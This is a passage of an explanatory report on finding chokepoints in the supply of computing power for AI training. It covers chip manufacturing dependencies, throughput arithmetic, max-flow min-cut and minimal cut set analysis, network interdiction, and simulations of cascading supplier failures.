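# Finding the Chokepoints in the Supply of Computing Power for AI Training

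## What a training run's computing power depends on

Training is the stage of AI development in which a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which are its internal numbers. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The industry calls these chips accelerators, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One to three firms dominate several steps in their supply chain, and the delivered chips also need a building, electricity, cooling and a fast network between them. A chokepoint in this supply is a dependency, or a small set of dependencies, whose loss would sharply cut the computing power available for training. Chokepoints matter to developers because a stopped run wastes very expensive equipment. Governments care about them partly because their own industries may depend on a factory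 abroad, and partly because whoever controls a chokepoint has some influence over who can train large models.

### From lithography machine to training cluster

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators using software that a handful of firms sell, but they do not make the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI.

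TSMC uses light to print the circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market, as the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* notes. The finished wafer carries leading-edge logic, the part of the chip that calculates. For the accelerators of 2025, TSMC made this logic with its 3- and 5-nanometre processes. The numbers are generation labels and no longer measure any feature on the chip.

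Logic is wasted when it has no data to process, so each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the logic and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which mounts the logic and memory together on one base to produce the accelerator. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version of it is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

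Non-Chinese designers of AI chips depend almost entirely on TSMC, but Huawei builds its chips through a separate, smaller manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. In 2024 TSMC's leadership put the company's share of the world's AI accelerators at 99%, a figure the OECD repeats. That figure fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

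ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies the EUV machines used to make both the logic and the memory in the same package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for new ASML machines at SK Hynix, a memory maker. The word "chain" is therefore slightly misleading for the main supply chain, because a single line of steps, each with its own suppliers, would not show this shared dependence.

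The accelerator then goes into a server, with ordinary processors to manage it, and the server goes into a rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 accelerators. The racks fill a data centre. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The data centre needs a grid connection (the physical link to the electricity network and the approval to use it) or its own power plant, and many cooling systems also need a reliable supply of water. Often the developer owns none of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. These companies run their data centres in cloud regions, groups of sites in one area that the provider operates as a unit and that may share power and network links.

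Accelerators need an interconnect, the data links between chips, racks and sites, to work together as a training cluster. In a large run, each accelerator works on part of the problem and must keep exchanging results with the others, so slow links leave chips idle. Despite this constraint, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

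### Training throughput

To say how much a failure costs, one needs a measure of what the cluster delivers. Training throughput is the amount of useful calculation per unit of time in a training run:

training throughput = accelerators in use × peak speed × utilisation × share of time the run is up

Peak speed is the maximum number of arithmetic operations per second that the manufacturer specifies for one accelerator. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the run achieves while it is running. "Useful" operations are those the model's mathematics requires, so calculations repeated to save memory do not count. The last factor accounts for interruptions. *LayerCheck* (2026), which presents a method for saving the state of a run, defines a similar measure as training time divided by the total time spent on training, saving checkpoints and recovery. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the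 run from which it can restart after a failure.

Take an invented developer that trains on 100,000 accelerators. Each has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives from Nvidia's specification for the GB200. Utilisation is 40%, inside the range of 30% to 55% that *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) gives for large runs, and the run is up 90% of the time. Then

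100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 0.90 = 9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.

*DES-LOC* (2025) estimates training time with a standard rule that a run takes six operations per parameter per token. A token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Our developer finishes in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

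If a fault in the interconnect cuts utilisation from 40% to 30%, throughput falls by a quarter and the run takes more than fifteen days, even though every accelerator is still there and drawing power. Losing 25,000 accelerators would have the same effect. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a given percentage loss in any of them cuts computing power by the same percentage, and if any factor is zero, the total is zero. A search for chokepoints therefore has to look beyond the factories that make the accelerators.

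The factors also affect one another. A larger cluster has more parts that can break and more traffic between them, so a developer that doubles its accelerators will usually get somewhat less than double the throughput.

Nvidia's headline speed for the 72-accelerator rack assumes "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros, and is twice the dense figure that most training can use. Utilisation therefore appears to halve if it is calculated from the sparse figure instead of the dense one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% in steady state and 18% averaged over all executed steps. The average is lower because the run is slow while it warms up after a restart. An estimate that starts from the 18% would count this warm-up twice if it also included it under time lost.

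*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) gives a similar formula from Google's engineers. It multiplies three fractions: the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once, the share of that time in which the job makes progress, and the speed of that progress as a fraction of the theoretical best. The first requires every chip to be available because in a synchronised run one missing chip can hold up the rest. The second excludes work done after the last checkpoint before a failure, because the run has to repeat it. These two rules matter for chokepoints because a small loss of hardware can reduce the run's useful computing power by far more than its share of the chips.

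The first factor, the number of accelerators in use, is much smaller than the number a developer has, because the developer also needs accelerators to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving users, with a higher share for research in 2024; most of the 2024 research share went to experiments, not to the final training runs of its models. With a similar split, the invented developer might have 500,000 accelerators, with 250,000 used to serve users, 150,000 for experiments and 100,000 for the big run. A developer that loses a tenth of its accelerators can protect the run by taking chips from other uses, but this means slower service or fewer experiments.

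A developer can also make up for low throughput by training for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the past growth in training computation to more chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer runs. So a modest cut in throughput may delay a model, and only a deep or lasting cut puts it out of reach.

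### Stock and flow

Factory output determines how many accelerators arrive each quarter, and so how fast the installed stock can grow. How much of that stock runs today depends on power, sites and interconnect.

The number of chips sold can exceed the number in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation. An H100-equivalent, as defined in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, compares a chip's on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. The gap of 4 million is based on an assumption that chips take one quarter to get from sale to operation, not on a count. If sites and power are late, the gap is wider and the chips sit in warehouses.

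An interruption to the flow of new chips affects developers more slowly than a failure in the running stock. If every accelerator factory stopped tomorrow, no training run would slow down that day. The installed chips would keep working and leave service gradually, over a typical lifespan that Epoch AI puts at three to six years. But the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the stock grows at that pace, a one-year stoppage would leave the world with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The same growth rate implies that the last two years of shipments make up about 84% of the stock, which is consistent with the "large majority" in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. A power failure cuts a site's throughput immediately, but throughput recovers when the electricity returns, provided nothing broke.

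TSMC already has a stock of ASML's machines in its factories. If ASML delivered no new ones, TSMC could keep printing wafers for as long as someone could maintain the existing machines, and the first effect would be that factories failed to expand. The further upstream a failure is, the longer it tends to take to affect a training run, which gives firms time to find substitutes where they exist.

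### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

Suppose a bakery has one oven, which is always full, and one water pipe, which it uses at a tenth of capacity. The oven is the bottleneck, the input whose capacity currently limits output. The bakery could sell more bread if it had a second oven, but a second pipe would not help. The pipe is still a chokepoint, because baking would stop if it burst. The oven is both a bottleneck and a chokepoint, since baking would also stop if it broke.

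Accelerators need logic, memory and packaging, and their production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", as Epoch AI puts it. In 2025, memory and packaging limited production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. Phones, PCs and network equipment took most of the remaining logic. Accelerators cannot be made without logic, but more of it would not have increased production that year.

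Whether an input is a chokepoint depends on how much of it is lost and how much other users can give up. If TSMC had lost a tenth of its leading-edge logic output, accelerator designers could perhaps have outbid phone makers for what remained and kept most of their supply. Losing a tenth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) output would have reduced their supply directly, because almost nobody else was using it.

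Prices and waiting times are poor guides to chokepoints. They reveal bottlenecks, but a chokepoint with spare capacity causes no shortages or queues in normal times. Counts of finished chips do not help much either because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and logic.

### Why hardware attracts governance

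Compute governance means steering or monitoring AI development through control or knowledge of computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces its appeal to four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs an industrial building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and read their specifications. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties because a government has only a few firms to watch or instruct. But the paper also notes that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, that most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and that training spread over many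 sites would be harder to detect. The concentration that creates chokepoints is a feature of today's market and could fade.

### Kinds of evidence

Graph theory models the supply as a network of dependencies and identifies the smallest sets of them whose joint failure would leave no working route to a running cluster. The result is exact for the modelled network, but its accuracy for the real supply depends on how accurate the model is. Simulations of supplier failure estimate how far a shortage would spread and how long stores of parts would hold it off. Capacity accounts show which input limits output now and how much slack the others have. Measurements from inside clusters show how much damage a broken link or a failed accelerator does to a run in progress. Only real disruptions show what firms had in store when a supply stopped, whom they turned to and how long they took to recover, but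 these disruptions are few and each had its own circumstances. Projections are attempts to predict which input will limit output in a few years' time, which matters a good deal to anyone drafting a control that will take years to negotiate.

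## How graph theory finds the smallest critical sets

Graph theory is the mathematics of points joined by links. Its main tool for finding critical sets came from an American study of the Soviet railways.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, a secret 1955 report for the US Air Force, T. E. Harris, a mathematician at RAND, and F. S. Ross, a retired general, estimated how much freight the Soviet Union could move by rail into Eastern Europe. They treated each railway division, the basic operating unit of a railway, as a point and estimated how many trains a day it could pass to its neighbours. At most 163,000 tons a day could reach their chosen destinations in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Austria. On their diagram a dashed line, "the bottleneck", crosses the links that set this limit. Much of the other track had spare capacity, and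 the best traffic pattern used only about 58% of the capacity in western Russia.

The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999 at the request of the mathematician Alexander Schrijver. Schrijver points out in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* that Harris and Ross cared more about the dashed line than about the tonnage, because the Air Force wanted to know where it could interrupt the traffic.

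Most specialists at the time judged a railway by its through lines, the separate routes that run from one end to the other. Harris and Ross objected that an air force could cut every one of these and trains might still get through on a route pieced together from the surviving sections. The same objection applies to counting an industry's end-to-end supply chains.

Harris passed the general problem to two colleagues, L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson. They proved the max-flow min-cut theorem in *Notes on Linear Programming* (1954), and their journal article *Maximal Flow Through a Network* followed in 1956. Ford and Fulkerson later wrote that Harris posed the problem in the spring of 1955, after the date of the proof, and Schrijver notes the discrepancy without resolving it. The theorem applies to a network with one source, one destination and a fixed capacity on each link. The largest possible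 flow through the network equals the capacity of its minimum cut, the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal separates the source from the destination.

Suppose a mine sends ore to a port through two junctions, A and B. The lines can carry 4 trains a day from the mine to A, 3 from the mine to B, 1 from A to B, 2 from A to the port and 5 from B to the port. The mine can get 6 trains a day to the port by sending 3 to A and 3 directly to B. Of the 3 sent to A, 2 go straight on to the port and 1 goes through B.

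The flow can never exceed the capacity of any set of links that separates the mine from the port, because every train has to cross that set. The rest of the proof shows that some set has exactly the capacity of the largest flow. To find it, we start with the largest flow, mark the mine, and keep marking every point that one more train could reach from a marked point over a link with room to spare. We also mark any point that sends trains directly to a marked point, because one of those trains could go another way instead. The marks cannot reach the port, because then another train could get through and the flow would not be the largest. When no more points can be marked, every link out of the marked area is full and every link back into it is empty, so the flow equals the capacity of the links leading out.

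In the example, the marks reach A, because the line from the mine to A has room for a fourth train, but they go no further. The links out of the marked area run from the mine to B (capacity 3), from A to B (capacity 1) and from A to the port (capacity 2), for a total capacity of 6.

Cutting the two lines that leave the mine also separates it from the port, and cutting only one of them does not, so they form a minimal cut set. But their combined capacity is 7, so they are not the minimum cut. A network can have many minimal cut sets, and finding chokepoints usually requires listing all of them.

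### Why accelerators are not like freight

A train needs a locomotive and wagons as well as track. In their examples, Harris and Ross assumed there were enough locomotives and wagons, although they mentioned CIA reports of a general shortage. They noted that an analyst could add these requirements to the model, but the basic flow network leaves them out. In the supply of accelerators, nearly every input is like the locomotives and wagons, because each unit needs it in addition to a route.

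This example uses an invented supply chain in its first year, with capacities measured in thousands of accelerators per quarter. A memory maker's capacity is the number of accelerators it can equip with memory, and a site's is the number it can install and power.

| Input | Suppliers and their capacities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | one maker, 120 | 120 |
| Memory | H1 50, H2 30, H3 10 | 90 |
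| Packaging | one packager, 100 | 100 |
| Sites | S1 60, S2 50 | 110 |

An accelerator needs logic AND memory AND packaging AND a site. For memory it can use H1 OR H2 OR H3. Capacities therefore add up within a row, and the smallest total sets the output:

output = min(120, 50 + 30 + 10, 100, 60 + 50) = 90.

Memory is the bottleneck. Packaging has 10 to spare, the sites 20 and logic 30.

The packager needs both logic and memory, but a flow network treats them as interchangeable. If this supply chain were drawn as a railway, with one line to the packager from the logic maker and one from each of the three memory makers, the packager would appear to receive up to 210 units a quarter and pass on 100. If all three memory makers closed, the logic maker's 120 units would still fill the packager, so the calculated output would stay at 100 even though the real output would be zero.

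The theorem can still be applied here by drawing the inputs one after another, as if each accelerator travelled through a logic stage, a memory stage, a packaging stage and a site. Suppliers of the same input become parallel links within a stage. The minimum cut is then the memory stage, whose capacity of 90 is the correct output. But this drawing is valid only if every supplier's product works with every other's and no dependency belongs to more than one stage. ASML's lithography machines break the second condition, because both logic makers and memory makers use them.

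In *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks*, Zhang, Lee and Modiano (2019) studied a related case, data networks in which each message must be processed by a computer along its route. They modeled this as a flow problem using two copies of the network, one for unprocessed messages and one for processed messages, connected at the computers. Each physical link appears in both copies, so a single failure removes two links from the model. They showed that the minimum cut in such a network can be larger than the maximum flow, and that finding the smallest combination of links and computers whose loss stops all traffic is NP-hard when there is more than one computer. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

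### Minimal cut sets from an AND/OR diagram

Boolean logic, the algebra of statements that are either true or false, represents these dependencies better than a flow model does. Reliability engineers have long used it to find the combinations of faults that can stop a plant. They start with the failure and work backwards to its causes.

The ANDs and ORs swap when the conditions for production are turned into conditions for failure. Production needs logic AND memory, so it stops if the logic OR the memory fails. Production can use H1 OR H2 OR H3 for memory, so the memory fails only if H1 AND H2 AND H3 fail.

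Let each supplier's name stand for the statement that the supplier is lost. Write OR as a plus sign and AND as a multiplication. Then the invented supply stops completely if

logic + packager + H1·H2·H3 + S1·S2

is true. Each term is a minimal cut set. There are four of them, two with a single member, one with two members and one with three.

A halving takes one more step because capacities now matter. Output starts at 90, so the question is which losses bring it to 45 or less. Memory has to lose at least 45 of its 90. Losing H1 takes away 50, which is enough. Losing both H2 and H3 takes away 40, which is not. Every combination that works therefore includes H1. The full list for memory is

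H1 + H1·H2 + H1·H3 + H1·H2·H3,

and it shrinks to H1 alone, because once the loss of H1 is enough, losing H2 as well adds nothing to the list. The sites have to fall from 110 to 45 or less. Neither site's loss achieves this alone, so the term is S1·S2. Four minimal sets halve the output: {logic}, {packager}, {H1} and {S1, S2}.

In this example, a few moderate losses in different rows do not add up to a halving of output. Losing H2, H3 and S1 leaves memory for 50 accelerators and room for 50, so output is 50, the same as if only S1 were lost. Because the scarcest input limits output, a loss in one row can add nothing to the effect of an equal or larger loss in another.

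The list also depends on how bad a failure has to be before it counts.

| Failure | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Any fall in output | {logic}, {packager}, {H1}, {H2}, {H3}, {S1}, {S2} |
| Output down by a third or more | {logic}, {packager}, {H1}, {H2}, {S1}, {S2} |
| Output down by half or more | {logic}, {packager}, {H1}, {S1, S2} |
| No output | {logic}, {packager}, {H1, H2, H3}, {S1, S2} |

H1 is a chokepoint if the concern is losing half the supply, but a much less serious problem if the concern is losing all of it. Calling a firm a chokepoint therefore means little without a threshold for how much lost supply matters.

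Boolean logic can also represent the shared dependencies that make the flow drawing inaccurate. Suppose S1 and S2 rely on the same grid connection, G. Each site is out of action if the site itself fails or G fails, so the last term becomes (S1 + G)·(S2 + G). This expands to S1·S2 + S1·G + G·S2 + G, which simplifies to G + S1·S2. The shared connection adds a single point of failure, {G}, that a count of sites would miss. Upstream suppliers shared by several chipmakers enter the calculation in the same way.

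### Three meanings of "smallest"

The order of the four sets that halve output depends on what one counts. The costs below are invented, like the rest of the example, and are in arbitrary units.

| Set | Suppliers | Combined capacity | Capacity that has to go | Cost to disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {logic} | 1 | 120 | 75 | 8 |
| {packager} | 1 | 100 | 55 | 6 |
| {H1} | 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| {S1, S2} | 2 | 110 | 65 | 4 |

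{logic}, {packager} and {H1} tie on number of suppliers, with one each. This is the measure that matters to a government that has to persuade firms, since each extra firm means another negotiation, possibly in another country. Most people also have this measure in mind when they speak of a single point of failure.

{H1} comes first when ranked by capacity. Memory is the bottleneck, so it has the least slack before output begins to fall. The minimum cut measures size by capacity, so it identifies the bottleneck and can miss a chokepoint like the logic maker.

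Ranked by cost, {S1, S2} comes first, although it has twice as many members as any of the other sets. These costs do not come from the diagram. For a government, the cost might be the compensation it would owe or the trade it would lose. An operator worried about accidents would rank the sets by their probability of failure instead. If the logic maker and the packager each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, H1 has a 2% chance and each site has a 20% chance, then the pair of sites is the most likely of the four sets to fail. The chance that both sites fail in the same year is 4%, provided their failures are independent. If the sites shared a grid connection, their failures would not be independent, and 4% would be too low.

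Published lists of chokepoints often use the first of these measures without identifying it, so a list made for one purpose can mislead a reader with a different purpose.

### Network interdiction

Minimal sets are easy to find by hand when there are only seven suppliers. Larger networks need an algorithm, and the difficulty depends greatly on the exact question.

Operations researchers call the general problem network interdiction. In *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs*, Zenklusen (2008) gives each link or point a capacity and a removal cost. The task is to choose removals within a budget that minimize the maximum flow through what remains. The term has a military origin, but Zenklusen also lists protecting power grids and controlling hospital infections among the uses. The solution also shows anyone trying to strengthen a network which links and points to protect.

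Finding which links to remove is easy when the goal is to stop the flow altogether. Computing a minimum cut with each link's removal cost in place of its capacity gives the set of links that separates source from destination at the lowest total removal cost. Standard software does this in moments for very large networks.

Deciding how to halve the flow on a limited budget is NP-hard in general when each link must be removed whole or left alone. One reason is that choosing which links to remove within a single cut is a knapsack problem, like packing a bag of limited size with objects of different bulk and value. But the problem remains hard even when every link takes the same effort to remove, as Zenklusen reports, although the best choice within a given cut is then to remove its largest links. The remaining difficulty is choosing which cut to attack, because the number of possible cuts can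 double with every point added to the network.

Approximate methods help little. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, gave the first approximate method with a guarantee. In a network with n points, the flow left by its choice of removals is at most 2(n − 1) times the flow that the best choice would leave. With 50 points that factor is 98, which is too loose to be useful in practice. They also showed that a much better guarantee would lead to a breakthrough on the problem of picking a fixed number of points in a network so that as many links as possible run between them.

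Better methods exist for networks that have a single source and a single destination and can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Supply networks seldom meet these conditions. Even a network of three suppliers who each sell to the same three customers can't be drawn without crossings, as in the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity.

The hardness results hardly limit the search for chokepoints on a map of firms and countries. They describe how the work grows when both the network and the number of removals can be large. *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* (2025) notes that when the number of removed links is fixed, one can solve the problem by trying every combination. A network with 1,000 dependencies has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which a computer can check one by one. A firm-level diagram of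 the accelerator industry may have only a few dozen entries. Thirty firms can be combined into about a billion sets, and testing each set takes a few additions and a comparison. The hardness is a real obstacle inside a training cluster with tens of thousands of network links.

A failure often removes only part of a supplier's capacity, as when a regulator sets a quota or a drought cuts a factory's water. If every unit of capacity is equally hard to remove, the minimum cut shows where the smallest reduction will lower the flow to a given target. The flow falls to the target only when the capacity of at least one cut does, and the minimum cut needs the smallest reduction because it starts with the least capacity. In the invented supply, with its stages drawn in a row, the minimum cut is the memory stage, and removing 45 units from it halves the output.

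The minimum cut can pick the wrong stage if removing a unit of capacity costs more at some stages than at others. Suppose a unit of memory capacity costs 3 to remove and a unit of site capacity costs 2. Halving output then costs 3 × 45 = 135 through memory, the stage the minimum cut picks, but only 2 × 65 = 130 through the sites. In a small diagram, one can compare the stages directly to find the cheapest. In a general network, unequal costs make partial reduction hard as well, and Zenklusen observes that allowing partial reduction changes neither the methods nor the results very much.

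### Several goods on the same links

The theorem also assumes that only one good moves through the network. It still holds with several sources and destinations if any source may serve any destination. But if particular goods have to reach particular places, the maximum flow can fall below the minimum cut. Ford and Fulkerson warned of this in their original article and gave a network in which the minimum cut is 4 and the maximum flow is 3.

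Three towns around a hub produce the same numbers. A line with a capacity of 2 joins each town to the hub. The first town has goods for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each unit of goods uses two lines, one into the hub and one out. The three lines have a combined capacity of 6, so at most 3 units can travel. But stopping all the traffic means removing two lines, with a combined capacity of 4, because two towns can still trade after the loss of any one line.

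Accelerators of different designs, and the phone chips that compete with them for leading-edge logic, are different goods in this sense. The minimum cut still gives an upper limit on total output, but the industry may be unable to reach it. If it can't, an analyst who treats that limit as actual output will overestimate spare capacity and judge the supply safer than it is.

Capacity also depends on the mix of goods. If one design takes twice as much packaging work as another, a packager that can finish 100 of the simpler design in a quarter can finish only 50 of the other. The single figure of 100 in the invented supply therefore holds for just one product mix. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of limits, can handle many goods with unequal needs. But it requires figures for how much of each input every design uses, and designers do not publish all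 of them.

### What the theory cannot supply

An analyst has to bring three things to the calculation from outside: the diagram, the capacities and the list of substitutes.

Drawing the diagram begins with deciding what counts as a point. Harris recalled, in an interview that Schrijver quotes, that a network model of the railways made no sense to him at first, because the place where two lines cross is nothing special. Ross saw that the railway divisions should be the points. Someone who maps the supply of accelerators has to choose between machines, factories, firms and countries, and the choice changes the answer. The invented supply lists logic and packaging separately, but TSMC does both, so on a map of firms {logic} and {packager} would largely merge into one set. On a map of countries, H1 and H2 might share an entry. A dependency that is missing from the map, as lithography is from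 the invented supply, can't appear in any cut set, and calculation won't reveal that it is missing.

Harris and Ross called estimating a single line's capacity "largely an art", and thought an exact solution of their own network pointless because the data were not accurate enough to justify it. They also doubted that a piece of track has a capacity of its own, since the number of trains it can carry depends on the yards and stations around it.

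In one of their examples, two towns are connected by a direct line that carries 30 trains a day and a roundabout route that carries 10. If the direct line fails, the roundabout route might carry 15 to 18, because it can then draw on stations at both ends that can handle 40. A link's capacity can therefore be much higher after a failure elsewhere than on an ordinary day.

The same effect could take H1 off the list of chokepoints. Without H1, the other two memory makers supply 40, less than half of normal output. If H2 and H3 can each produce 15% more in an emergency, they supply 46, and output stays just above half. The sets that halve output through memory are then {H1, H2} and {H1, H3}, so a modest error in two capacities can change whether H1 counts as a single point of failure.

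No such error could remove {logic} from the list, because there is only one logic maker and output is zero without it, whatever its capacity. An analyst can therefore separate the sets that follow from the shape of the diagram, which hold even if the capacity data are wrong, from sets like {H1}, which depend on accurate figures for every supplier in the row.

The logic depends on the claim that no other firm could do the work, but this is rarely a yes-or-no question. A second maker might have a process that yields slower chips, or might need a year to adapt a design to its factory. Memory from H2 may fit an accelerator in principle but be unusable this quarter because the designer has never tested it. The diagram must either show each of these cases as an OR or leave it out. It also doesn't include time, so it cannot represent a three-month stock of parts, a rival that arrives after twelve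 months, or a supplier that goes bankrupt because its customer has stopped buying.

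## Simulations of supplier failure in real supply networks

In a simulation, a substitute can be partly available and can become less available as other suppliers fail, whereas in an AND/OR diagram it is either available or not. But a realistic simulation requires a record of who sells to whom, which most firms keep secret.

Ecuador's tax office has such a record because it collects firms' reports of their sales to one another for value-added tax. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) uses the 2015 data to rebuild the country's supply network. The network has 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers, and each link has the value of a year's sales.

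### How a failure spreads in the model

The simulation closes a firm and follows the losses in rounds. It calculates a customer's loss by multiplying how much output the supplier has lost, how much of the input the customer bought from that supplier, and how hard the supplier is to replace. The model uses an expert survey to separate essential inputs from the rest. If several essential inputs run short, the scarcest one limits the customer's output. Shortages of other inputs do less harm, and their effects add up. Losses also spread to suppliers, because a firm that produces less buys less.

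The rounds stop when no firm's output changes by more than about 1%. The fraction of all output lost by then is the economic systemic risk index (ESRI) of the initial failure. In this model, 64 firms each have an index above 0.8, so closing any one of them would stop more than 80% of the country's output.

Most of what follows depends on how the model handles replacement:

difficulty of replacement = the firm's normal sales ÷ sales of its industry that are still running (at most 1).

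A firm with a small market share is normally easy to replace, but this becomes hard when its competitors are also in trouble.

### The amplification factor

To compare a joint failure with separate ones, Fialkowski and colleagues define

amplification factor = output lost when the firms fail together ÷ sum of the losses when each fails alone.

In the invented supply chain from the previous section, normal output is 90. Losing site S1 cuts it to 50 and losing S2 cuts it to 60, so the separate losses are 40 and 30. Losing both cuts it to zero, so the factor is 90 ÷ (40 + 30), or about 1.3. For the memory maker H1 and site S1, the factor is only 0.56 because the two shortages overlap.

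If each site instead had room for 95, losing either one would cause no loss of supply, but losing both would still cause a total loss, so the factor would be infinite. Spare capacity protects against single failures, but it also means that testing suppliers one at a time won't reveal how critical the pair is.

### Searching by shrinking random sets

Fialkowski and colleagues set aside the 95 firms whose failure alone would reduce output by more than 10%, because finding them doesn't require a sophisticated search. The remaining 86,290 firms form about 3.7 billion pairs, too many to simulate. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% amplified losses more than fourfold, and these did very little damage. No sampled pair that reduced national output by at least 1% amplified losses more than twofold.

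Random pairs were thus a poor way to find the dangerous ones. The search that worked starts with much larger groups:

1. Draw 500 firms at random and simulate the failure of all of them at once.
2. Keep the group only if the joint loss is at least three times the sum of the 500 separate losses.
3. Spare one firm and simulate the failure of the other 499. If the loss falls by more than 10%, that firm is part of the cause. Repeat this for every firm in the group.
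4. The firms that pass this test form the small critical set, usually a pair or a triple.

The result resembles a minimal cut set in which strong amplification counts as the system's failure. The method saves computation because one simulation of 500 firms tests all 124,750 pairs among them together. The researchers drew 100,000 groups of 500 firms and another 100,000 groups of 100, and only 235 groups passed the second step. The whole search took an estimated 360,000 simulations, including one for each individual firm.

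Any given pair had a 96.8% chance of appearing together in at least one of the groups of 500. For a given triple, the chance was only about 2%, so the search must have missed most dangerous triples. It can also miss dangerous pairs when two of them are in the same group, because sparing a firm from one pair leaves the other pair to do the damage. As a check, the researchers simulated every pair in a smaller network of 890 firms around Ecuador's soft-drink makers. The search had found every pair there that amplified more than threefold and reduced output by more than 10%.

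In the national network it found 86 pairs, 53 triples, 17 sets of four and 4 sets of five. Of the pairs, 28 would each stop more than 90% of output. The two failures in the most extreme pair would stop a total of 0.36% of output if they happened separately (a summed single risk of 0.0036) but 94% if they happened together, an amplification factor of 257.

The same search on tax data from 2010 found a similar number of very damaging pairs, but only three pairs appeared in both years. An economy can apparently remain vulnerable in this way while the firms involved change, so a list of critical pairs would need regular updating.

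### Why the dangerous pairs are hard to guess

Both firms in the extreme pair repair metal products, one with 94.3% of that market and the other with 2.4%. The smaller firm supplies one of the 64 firms whose failure stops most of the economy. If the smaller firm closes alone, the model assumes that this customer can easily find another repairer, and the formula passes on only about 2.5% of the shock. If the larger firm closes too, hardly any of the industry is left, and the figure rises to 73.7%. The customer then fails, and most of the network fails as a result.

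In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, the two firms belong to different industries, and the failure of one disrupts the industry that would otherwise have replaced the other.

Market share is a poor guide to how much damage two suppliers would cause by failing together. In a smaller network around Ecuador's seafood processors, the largest cargo handler has a third of its market, and its failure alone reduces the network's output by 6.5%. The failure of a competitor with about 5% of the market reduces output by 0.2%. If both fail, the network loses 35% of its output, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. But if the largest handler fails together with a different competitor, which has 4.7% of the market, the loss is only 6.7%, slightly less than the sum. The damage depends on which customers rely on the failed firms and whether those customers can switch to another supplier.

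Closing two metal repair firms would probably not stop 94% of a country's production, because customers would postpone repairs, pay more or hire someone from abroad. The model leaves out prices, imports, inventories and timing, and Fialkowski and colleagues suggest treating the losses as an upper bound if the cascades take months. The mechanism is more credible than the 94% figure, because a standard model of failing banks, which contains no substitution, produced no amplification when they ran it on pairs of banks.

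### Alternative suppliers in the car industry

Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, include some of what the Ecuador model leaves out. They used a commercial database to build a network of about 77,000 firms in the global car industry, and simulated it week by week. A customer that loses a supplier asks up to three possible replacements a week, whose spare capacity averages a quarter of their current deliveries. The customer fails if it has not found replacement supply by the time its stocks would run out, or if it has no one left to ask.

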